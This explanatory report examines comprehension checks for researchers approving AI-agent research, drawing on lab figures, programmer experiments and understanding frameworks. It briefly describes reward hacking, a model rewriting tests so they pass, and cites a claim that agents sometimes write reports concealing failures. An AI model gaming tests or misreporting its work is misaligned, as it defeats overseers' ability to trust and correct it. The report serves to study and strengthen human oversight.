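# Comprehension checks for researchers who approve AI-produced research

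## What does a researcher approve when an AI has done the work?

A comprehension check requires a person to show that they understand a piece of work before their approval of it counts. A doctoral thesis defense is one example. These checks have begun to matter for AI research because AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and run many of the experiments, and a human researcher often does little more than accept the result. A sign-off is a named person's acceptance of a piece of work, which allows others to use it, release it or build on it. The approver is the researcher whose sign-off the work needs.

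A researcher can sign off on work without understanding it. Comprehension checks are meant to prevent this. Most of the relevant experiments involve programmers and code, so applying the results to research requires an extra inference.

### From a short request to a finished report

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads files, writes and runs code, checks the output and chooses its next step without waiting for a person. A researcher might ask an agent, in a few sentences, to find out whether a change to a model's training makes the model behave better. The agent reads the existing code, writes whatever the experiment needs, and launches and monitors the runs on a computing cluster. It then writes a script that turns the logs into numbers. Finally, it writes a report of a page or two, which may be all the researcher sees.

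*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its Claude models internally, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag behind the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same job would ordinarily take two to three days of work.

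A larger project, from April 2026, asked a group of agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with each other over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. They closed 97% of the gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which an approver would want to know before building on it.

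A person can sign off at several points along this path, by accepting new code into the shared codebase, accepting the conclusion of an experiment, or deciding that the conclusion should shape the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) places people mostly at the later points, where they set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. AI already does some of the review at the earlier points. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed code change before it can merge. So an approver may well be reading an agent's report on code that one agent wrote and another reviewed.

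### How much of the research this describes

The most direct figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. Soni (2026) reported the main numbers for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. As of August, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% in March. It at least collaborates on more than 90% and works fully autonomously on none of the work that Anthropic measured.

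Anthropic took its definition of "leads" from a scale that the research group Epoch AI proposed in June in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, each with a rating from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | All of it |
| 1, marginal | Lookups, brainstorming, polish | Works as before |
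| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves outputs |
| 5, autonomous | The task end to end | Little or nothing |

In the right-hand column, the human "reviews everything" at level 2 but only "approves outputs" at level 4. The level 4 definition does not require the human to have read or understood the work behind those outputs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes the same point about the 26%, which counts work that a human approved, whether or not they understood it.

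The 26% figure deserves some caution because it is a Claude model's estimate of how much Claude models contributed, on a scale that Epoch AI itself calls quite subjective. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels on that scale.

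The evaluator METR provides a partial outside view, having studied Anthropic from August to October with internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Together, the two accounts suggest that humans still direct the most important parts of the work, and that a large and fast-growing share of the rest comes to them for approval.

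The shares are higher for code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at 80% in an interview. Bodkin and colleagues, who cite chief executive Sundar Pichai for Google's figure, put the share at 75% or more of new code at all three companies. The companies may not be counting the same thing, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking them.

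Volume has grown along with the share. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of that text was probably never meant for people to read, but researchers' reading speed has not increased at a similar rate.

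Some researchers say they have mostly stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that human researchers are losing both the ability and the will to own model-driven research, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon said there was no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's model, to read and use the output of the first. roon added that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee noticed the loss of understanding only once something had failed, describing days when everything breaks, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

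These are three people's remarks, and Bodkin and colleagues gathered them in support of a proposal. They show that the practice exists at two leading laboratories and leave open how common it is. (The same paper also measured falling rates of review comments in open-source AI projects.)

### An invented example

In an invented example, a laboratory's model sometimes engages in reward hacking, which means it games the test instead of doing the task, for instance by rewriting a program's tests so that they pass. A researcher asks an agent to find out whether a change to the training recipe reduces this behaviour. The agent trains one model with the change and one without it, and puts each through 500 test runs. A script then searches the log of every run for signs of reward hacking.

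In a short summary, the agent reports that the training change cut reward hacking from 60 of 500 runs (12%) to 20 of 500 (4%), and recommends adopting the change.

In the second set, however, 250 of the runs crashed before finishing. Their logs contained no evidence of reward hacking, so the script counted them as clean.

| | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 500 | 500 |
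| Runs that crashed | 0 | 250 |
| Runs completed | 500 | 250 |
| Runs with reward hacking | 60 | 20 |
| Rate in the summary | 12% | 4% |
| Rate among completed runs | 12% | 8% |

Among the runs that finished, the rate is 20 of 250, or 8%. That is twice the rate in the summary, and it cuts the reduction from two thirds to one third. A fall from 60 in 500 to 20 in 500 is about 4.7 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance, but a fall from 60 in 500 to 20 in 250 is about 1.7, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Even 8% is not a safe estimate for the whole set, because nobody knows how the crashed runs would have turned out. The true rate could be anywhere from the summary's 4%, if none of them would have involved reward hacking, to 54%, if all of them would have. The summary also gives readers no reason to ask why half the runs crashed after the training change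 and none before it.

Suppose an approver reads only the summary. They know the field well, and perhaps they suggested the training change themselves and expected it to work. The percentages match the counts beside them. The code passed its automated review because the script does what it was written to do, which is count the runs without a hacking flag. Nothing looks odd and several more reports are waiting, so the approver signs, and the change goes into the recipe for the next model. To catch the fault, they would have had to ask how many runs finished, open the analysis script, or read a handful of logs from the second set, any of which might have taken ten minutes.

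### What the signature settled

The approver in the example gave a hollow approval, which is a sign-off by someone who does not understand the work well enough to judge it. The term describes a person's understanding of one piece of work and implies nothing about their general competence. A leading expert on reward hacking could also have given the same page a hollow approval.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes hollow approvals more likely. People show it even when the output is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect it with other pressures on people who oversee agents. Agents ask for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop attending to what they approve. People are also more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own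 view, as approvers do whenever they start from the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, partly because agents sometimes write reports that conceal failures. But in the invented case, an honest summary of a faulty count was enough to produce a hollow approval.

An approver's signature seems to settle three separate questions at once: whether the result is correct, whether the approver understands it, and who is accountable for it.

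Whether a result is correct and whether its approver understands it are separate questions. If no run had crashed, 4% would have been right, and the same approver would have signed a correct result without understanding it any better. An approver who understood the experiment thoroughly could still have missed the fault. Correctness can also be tested without human understanding, for example by repeating the experiment or having another AI review it, but these methods help only up to a point. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Bodkin and colleagues hold that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone proves that such review is adequate.

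A researcher who signs off on the work is accountable for it, even if they never understood it. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI research agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. The scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what they did, and answer questions from colleagues and the public. An approver who doesn't understand the work will have trouble answering those questions. Bodkin and colleagues use the researcher M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system that they could neither understand nor control.

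An approval given without comprehension still identifies the person to ask when something goes wrong, so Bodkin and colleagues put it slightly too strongly when they call it meaningless. But it is no evidence that the result is right. The approver in the example would have signed whether the true rate was 4% or 8%, so a colleague can't tell from the signature which it was.

Comprehension checks aim at the question of understanding, in the hope that correctness will benefit. They take four main forms:

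- A quiz gate blocks approval until the approver correctly answers questions about the work, such as how the analysis treated runs that did not finish.
- An explain-back gate blocks approval until the approver has explained the work in their own words to a grader's satisfaction.
- In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a sample of finished work and examine the people responsible for it aloud.
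- An AI tutor teaches the approver about the work before the approver takes a test or signs.

Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed the audit, know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that requires people to demonstrate understanding before development or use can continue.

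## How well do people understand AI work that they have accepted?

Comprehension checks are worth doing only if people often accept AI work that they don't understand. No published trial seems to have tested this on researchers who approve an agent's experiments. The nearest evidence comes from four small experiments in which programmers, many of them students, produced code with an AI's help and then took a test of their understanding. These programmers had prompted for the code and used it, so they had more contact with the work than an approver who reads only an agent's summary.

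### Finding planted errors

An approver needs to notice errors, and one of the experiments tested almost exactly that. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three short Java programming tasks. Each participant solved one task by hand, solved another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The experimenter then planted four errors in each of the participant's two solutions, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code. Nobody had told them about this test while they were programming.

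| | Wrote it by hand | Produced it with the chatbot | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Finds that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The loss from using the chatbot is modest. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, participants needed about 42 seconds to find each error in the chatbot's code and 33 in their own, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Some of this difference probably reflects memory of the code rather than understanding. The chatbot also cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, which seems to outweigh an extra half minute of searching and a few more missed errors. However, each task needed only one function,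 and several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the program.

The last column matters more for sign-off, because someone approving work that an agent did alone is reading code they haven't seen before, if they read it at all. Participants reading unseen code missed a third of the errors, even though they knew there were errors and had only one short function to search. Approvers often have far more to read and no such warning. But they can run the code and look things up, which participants could not do during the search.

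### Questions about one's own code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied which parts of understanding are missing. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that only helped with syntax and gave generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then answered twelve questions that a language model had tailored to their program.

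| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent users could barely recognise their own programs. The 23-point gap on the purpose of the code is more worrying, because an approver rarely needs to remember which of two equivalent snippets a program contains. However, the two groups scored about the same on the questions about changes, which seem closest to what an approver has to judge. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. If the second explanation is right, someone could pass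 a quiz on the effects of changes and still fail one on the code itself.

The students also had to add features to their games without the agent. The two groups did about equally well, because the agent users started from more complete programs but understood them less. After the researchers adjusted for that head start, the agent users did worse. The comparison group also had some AI help, so the study measures the effect of having an agent write the code. A comparison with no AI might have come out differently.

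### Learning an unfamiliar system

The best-known result in this area is about learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. InfoQ (2026) describes the developers as mostly junior, and all of them were new to Trio. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write both solutions in full. All of the developers then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

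The paper reports that the AI group scored 17 percentage points lower, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, so the AI group earned about a quarter fewer marks. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which test the skill an approver would most want. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

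A developer could do badly on general questions about Trio and still understand the program they had just submitted, so this experiment is less direct evidence about accepted work than the first two.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) found no clear loss of comprehension when 15 graduate students used GitHub's Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. The students worked first without Copilot and then with it. Copilot halved the time they needed for the first part of the work and raised the average number of automated tests passed from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. On questions about the application, they scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it (p = 0.59). Fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate loss, and the students already knew the application when they used Copilot, which could have hidden a loss. Oertel and colleagues cite another small experiment,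 by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 people, that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

Both averages in Qiao and colleagues' study are low. Even after working on the application without Copilot for up to half an hour, the students lost nearly half the marks on average. A poor score on a comprehension check therefore doesn't show that AI caused the problem, and a pass mark near 100% would fail many people who had done the work themselves. Passing tests didn't guarantee understanding either. One student's Copilot-assisted code passed all 13 tests, but the student scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

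These results may not hold for research. An experienced researcher knows their field far better than a student knows an unfamiliar library, and may spot an implausible result without reading any code. But the researcher may be approving days of an agent's work, while these participants dealt with an hour's work or less. The assistants were also old by late-2026 standards. A better model could help people understand a program by writing code that is easier to follow, or it could leave them understanding less because they no longer need to correct its mistakes. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants said that their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look for the planted errors.

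### Why some users understood much more than others

The averages hide wide differences among people who had the same tool. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of everyone in their study and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Users in three of the patterns averaged 65%, 68% and 86% on the quiz, about as good as or better than the group without AI. They asked only conceptual questions, asked for explanations along with the code, or generated the code first and then questioned the assistant until they understood it. Users in the other three patterns averaged 39%, 35% and 24%. They delegated everything, gradually came to delegate as they worked, or relied on the AI to fix their errors.

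The 86% came from people who had the AI generate the work first and asked questions afterwards. This is encouraging for comprehension checks, which also happen after the AI has done the work. But the sample was small, with 26 AI users split across six patterns, or about four people per pattern on average.

The other experiments had similar results. In the Copilot session of Qiao and colleagues' study, students with above-average understanding went back 10.8 times to look at code after writing it, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. The weaker group spent 24% of the session reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the stronger group. In Balepur and colleagues' study, seven students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, and six who accepted edits automatically averaged 62%, though the first group had also done better on a web programming test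 beforehand. Oertel and colleagues found that participants who pasted in the task description and kept most of the generated code took longer to find each error.

All of these people chose their own way of working, so their habits may have produced their understanding, or people who understood more may have had better habits. Only an experiment that imposes the habit, for example with an explain-back gate, can distinguish between these explanations.

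Asking approvers whether they understand the work would be simpler than testing them, and self-ratings are somewhat informative. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 20% less time per error. In Balepur and colleagues' study, self-ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. However, 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings in Oertel and colleagues' experiment rated their understanding of the chatbot code and their own code equally. The median rating for both was 5, the maximum. An approver with a deadline also has a reason to exaggerate, which the participants in these experiments did not have.

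### How scientists check AI code

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) provide the only evidence here from working researchers. In July and August 2025, they asked scientists who program, most of them at American universities, to describe one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided the output was acceptable. Of the 506 usable accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output and 19.4% reading the code. Only 2.8% mentioned asking the AI to explain the code. Automated tests were equally rare, and 2.0% mentioned asking a colleague to check. An account could mention more than one of these methods.

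The researchers counted only what people wrote down. Someone who read every line of code but described only the resulting graph would not appear in the 19.4%, so the true share who read the code is probably higher. The survey also covers an early stage of AI use, when ChatGPT was the main tool for 62% of respondents and Claude Code, an agent, for 1.4%. People who use an agent may not even see the code, as they would when copying it from a chat window.

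Running the code and inspecting its output are sensible first checks, but neither would have revealed the fault in the invented reward-hacking example, because the script ran without an error and produced a believable percentage.

Survey respondents also reported how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. This confidence was not reliably related to the checks they reported, but it tended to be higher among people who trusted the tool more or felt surer that they could manage the task unaided. So an approver who feels sure they have checked a result properly has not necessarily checked it more thoroughly than anyone else.

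### Fewer comments on larger changes

In 2,135 open-source AI repositories, Bodkin and colleagues compared pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from early 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026. In both periods, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged changes with no detected AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with traceable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more active contributors. For 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, the rate fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. In a fixed set of active projects, the rate for those accounts remained higher, at around 40%.

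Comments fell much more than reviews did. In early 2024, human reviewers left about 4 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, they left 1.8 per thousand (46% of the earlier rate) on changes without detected AI use and 1.4 (36%) on changes with it.

Most of this decline comes from the changes getting larger. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 without detected AI use and about 770 with it. Comments per reviewed change fell by about a quarter in both groups, from roughly 1.45 to 1.1. Larger changes give reviewers more to understand, so the rate per line is still somewhat informative. But the line counts include automatically generated files and copied libraries, which reviewers have little reason to discuss.

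Even if comments have really fallen, reviewers may not understand less. A confused reviewer may comment more than one who fully understands the change, because they have more questions. AI-written code may contain fewer of the small faults that attract comments, or an automated reviewer may have caught them first. Code authors may also settle questions with their agent before review. The steady 80% can overstate understanding, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading counts the same as one who spent an hour on the code. Bodkin and colleagues claim only that the decline in comments suggests reduced attention, which seems right.

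The comparison between AI and non-AI changes is even weaker. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, but many tools leave no trace, so AI must also have written some of the changes counted as unassisted.

### Twice the output, with no rise in the share reverted

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, but the share that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. The code apparently did not go wrong more often, though one would expect it to if people were approving large amounts that they couldn't judge.

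This finding deserves a lot of weight. The four experiments had 156 participants in total, working on exercises, while He and colleagues observed five times as many people doing their jobs. Perhaps the reviewers still understood the changes well enough, or perhaps tests and automated review caught what the reviewers no longer did. In the second case, understanding may matter less for ordinary software than advocates of comprehension checks suppose. Either explanation makes it harder to justify a time-consuming check on every code change.

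Developers revert a change when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it. Often they fix the fault with a further change instead, which doesn't count as a revert. The revert count also misses faults that nobody has found, and people who understand the code less may find fewer. A constant revert rate also hides growth in the total number of reverts. A firm that reverts 2% of its changes undoes 20 out of 1,000, and 40 when output doubles to 2,000.

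Faults that don't lead to a revert are more common in research than in product work. When a product feature breaks, a user complains or an alarm goes off. The counting script in the invented example gave a wrong answer but never failed, so nobody would have had a reason to revert it. The effect of that answer on the next model would also be hard to separate from the effects of every other change. The company's record is good evidence that doubling output did not raise the rate of obvious breakage, but it can't show whether the people who approved the changes understood them.

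## How much must an approver understand, and what may be taken on trust?

A comprehension check needs a standard for what the approver must understand, because someone can understand one aspect of a piece of work and not another. In the web-game experiment, for example, the agent users matched the comparison group in understanding the effects of changes but not in understanding the purpose of the code.

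Many sign-off procedures avoid this problem by having no standard. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, points out that a person who understands nothing about an output can satisfy any rule that only requires them to approve or reject it. Some coding agents, for example, ask the user to allow a command whose consequences the user can't realistically assess in the time available.

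### Being able to use what one knows

One possible standard comes from safety engineering. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, takes it from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. On Elgin's account, a person who understands a topic has a connected body of information about it that is based on fact, revises it when the evidence changes, and can use it to reach conclusions they were not given. If a report says that reward hacking fell from 12% to 4%, an approver shows some understanding in this sense by working out what the rate would be without the crashed runs, but none by reciting the reported figures.

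Elgin also holds that understanding usually depends on "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but are "true enough" for the purpose. The counting script in the invented example uses one when it treats every run without a reward-hacking flag as clean. This is never exactly right, since a script can overlook things. It may be close enough when every run finishes, but it isn't when half of them crash. An approver who doesn't know that the analysis makes this simplification can't notice when it is no longer close enough.

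A coherent account also needs what Bloomfield calls a tether to reality, meaning evidence that is a real sample of the thing it stands for. The log of a finished run with no reward hacking is a sample of clean behaviour. The agent's summary was coherent, but half of the runs behind its second figure had crashed, so their logs were not samples of clean behaviour.

Approvers can't simply judge for themselves whether they meet this standard. Bloomfield cites psychological research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a complex system in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

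### The Personal Understanding Statement

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, base two documents on Elgin's account. In one, the Understanding Basis, experts on the system explain why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. They start from a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. They then add the simplifications the argument uses and any points where it conflicts with outside sources.

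The person who has to decide writes the other document, the Personal Understanding Statement. Its top claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB", where UB is the Understanding Basis. The decision-maker has to support this claim for four objects of understanding:

- the safety justification, which is the argument and evidence that the system is safe
- the system in its context, including the people and equipment around it
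- the decision, including its purpose and what follows if it is wrong
- the choice to frame the decision this way and not another

For a research result, the safety justification would become the argument from the data to the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues treat the choice of frame as a precondition for the rest, because a person can understand everything about a decision and still be answering the wrong question. In the reward-hacking example, "Should we adopt this training change?" may be the wrong question while nobody knows why half the runs crash after the change.

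For each object, the decision-maker shows their grasp through five capabilities. The questions in the last column apply them to the invented example.

| Capability | What the person must be able to do | A question for the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | How did 500 logs become a rate of 4%? |
| Explain | Retell the argument in their own words | What did the experiment compare, and what did it find? |
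| Predict | Say how the case would behave if part of it changed | What would the rate be if the script skipped unfinished runs? |
| Challenge | Think of plausible ways the case could be wrong | What could lower the count without changing the model's behaviour? |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision | If the rate might be 8% or more, what further evidence would justify adoption? |

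Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be a particularly important capability to demonstrate. However, prediction questions did not separate the two groups in the web-game experiment, which is a reason for caution.

The team tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. Over 12 weeks, four team members played the experts and the decision-maker, and each designed tests for one of the four objects. Some of the tests are demanding. In one, the decision-maker explains the system to a colleague without notes and then answers questions for 15 minutes. In another, they predict the consequences of six changes that an expert has kept secret, and must get at least five right or give good reasons for their answers. To pass a third, they must find all of the two or three errors planted in a plausible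 analysis.

Barrett and colleagues devised these tests but did not administer them, so there is no evidence yet that the tests can distinguish people who understand a case from people who don't. One of the planned tests still has no content, and the decision-maker would mark several others themselves.

The planted-error test looks too strict. In the Java experiment by Oertel and colleagues, programmers found 88.5% of the errors planted in code they had written by hand. If that rate applied to each error independently, about 22% of such programmers would miss at least one of two errors, and about 31% would miss at least one of three. These would be false holds, where someone fails a check on work they understand.

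Writing the statements exposed gaps, even though the team members had worked on the case. One wrote that they did not understand at all how the case had reached its top-level probability of 1 in 10,000, and that the decision depended on it. Earlier in the trial, the team had also changed its question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more safety controls. This is weak evidence, since the team was trying out its own method on an imaginary company, but it suggests that filling in the form can be useful before anyone sets a test.

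### What an approver can take on trust

Nobody can reconstruct every part of a large project, so the statement allows some parts to be taken on trust. The decision-maker labels each part of the case "direct grasp" if they can reconstruct, explain and defend it themselves, or "warranted deference" if they can't but know what role it plays and can state their grounds for trusting the people who produced it.

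Barrett and colleagues leave open what counts as good grounds. They describe a chief executive who defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers, and they ask what could justify the whole chain. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses a partial answer from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Writing about political authority, Raz held that people can rightly follow an authority without understanding its reasoning if they can assess its track record, but only while they can still evaluate its performance independently.

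Suppose a laboratory has accepted 200 reports from an AI agent and never found a serious fault. If nobody looked closely, the record would be the same whether or not the reports were sound. Ten reports whose results people had reproduced from the raw logs would be better grounds for trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, which is sensible only if someone has measured that reliability independently of the approvals.

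Deference to colleagues can fail in a similar way. One of the RobotCorp tests is what the decision-maker would do if they learned that the technical team had not adequately understood a risk either. This could easily happen in AI research, because the colleague may also have read only the agent's summary. Bodkin and colleagues therefore require at least one responsible person to understand each key aspect of a project, and they set three tiers for how deep that understanding must be.

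Whatever the decision-maker doesn't grasp goes into a register. Each entry records how much they grasp (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on it. If the decision doesn't depend on it, the gap is harmless and they can leave it. Otherwise they have to close the gap, defer with stated grounds, or decline to decide. A short register for the invented example might look like this:

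| Item | Approver's grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the training change alters the model's internal workings | Its role only | No, only the effect on behaviour matters | Record the gap and move on |
| How the script recognises reward hacking | Its role only | Yes | Defer, if a colleague has compared its flags with a hand-read sample of logs |
| How the script counts runs that did not finish | Not at all | Yes | Find out before signing |
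| Whether the test tasks resemble the model's real work | Partially | Yes | Ask for evidence, or approve only a further trial |

The entry on unfinished runs would have prevented the hollow approval. But that entry is easy to write once you know about the crashes, and an approver who had read only the summary might never have thought of it. Barrett and colleagues' remedy, taken from industrial hazard analysis, is for the decision-maker to apply a fixed list of prompts, such as "no", "partial" and "assumed", to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence. Applying "partial" to the claim of 500 runs leads fairly directly to asking whether all 500 finished. Nobody has tested whether a busy approver would make that connection.

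The register also has to stay short. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends some deliberate friction for people who oversee agents, but warns that too many requests for verification can cause approval fatigue. A register with forty entries for every experiment would probably have the same effect.

### Is there a minimum?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, argue that human oversight becomes empty below a certain level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can check more than whether an output looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop. Being strong in one of these capacities doesn't make up for lacking another. In the invented example, an approver would need to look for evidence against the 4%,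 work out without the agent's help how the script produced it, and refuse to sign once they learned that half the runs had crashed.

Lin and colleagues call their minimum threshold of understanding "abstract by design" and leave each field to define its own. They suggest tests for software, such as diagnosing a planted bug without AI, but they give no passing score for any field and no procedure for setting one.

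The paper is also unclear about how much of the reasoning a person must be able to reconstruct. Its abstract says the threshold does not require reconstructing all of it, but the paper later proposes drills in which people reconstruct a task from first principles without AI. A strict reading of the requirement would leave far less room for warranted deference than a loose one.

It isn't clear that a sharp threshold exists either. Lin and colleagues claim that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls far enough, and cite earlier work in support, but present no data of their own showing such a collapse. Participants in the Java experiment found fewer errors in chatbot code than in their own, and fewer still in code they had never seen, which looks more like a gradual decline. The experiment compared only three conditions, so it can't rule out a threshold at a lower level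 of understanding. But if understanding helps by degrees, any pass mark is a compromise between the risk of a bad approval and the effort of preventing one. A laboratory could then reasonably ask for more understanding of a change to its next model than of a minor plotting script.

When nobody can meet the standard, Lin and colleagues say the organisation should redesign the work, narrow the person's role (for instance by adding a second reviewer), or move responsibility to people who can exercise it. It should not leave someone accountable for work they cannot judge.

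### What existing rules require

Rules about AI-assisted work mostly specify who is responsible and give little guidance on how much that person must understand. Pennock sets out a duty to answer questions, which comes close to requiring understanding, but the questions often come after publication, and nobody has to answer them before signing.

Open-source projects have begun to set rules for AI-written contributions. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) reports that the Linux kernel community requires contributors to label AI-assisted work, while the Rust project bans "vibecoded" contributions. A label doesn't show whether the contributor understood the code. Under the definition that the paper takes from the programmer Simon Willison, code isn't vibe-coded if the developer has reviewed, tested and understood all of it, even if a model wrote every line. On that definition,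 the ban comes closer than the label to requiring comprehension, but maintainers can't tell from the code alone whether the contributor understood it.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, but it doesn't specify well how much understanding is enough. The requirement also concerns understanding the system rather than each piece of work it produces, so an approver could know an agent's usual weaknesses and still have no idea what it did in a particular experiment.

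Some older industries go further. Bloomfield draws on the UK's nuclear safety principles to argue that decision-makers should understand the risks well enough to make valid decisions and accept responsibility. Nuclear operators have to prove their knowledge to get a licence. But as Bodkin and colleagues note, such licences cover engineered systems whose theory is well understood, unlike that of modern AI models. A licence also certifies a person's general competence rather than their grasp of a particular piece of work.

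### The case against requiring understanding

The strongest case against a comprehension requirement comes from mathematics. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits David Hilbert with defining a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from earlier statements. If A and "A implies B" have both appeared, B may come next. The definition doesn't require anyone to read the proof, and a computer can check every step, as proof-checking programs such as Lean do.

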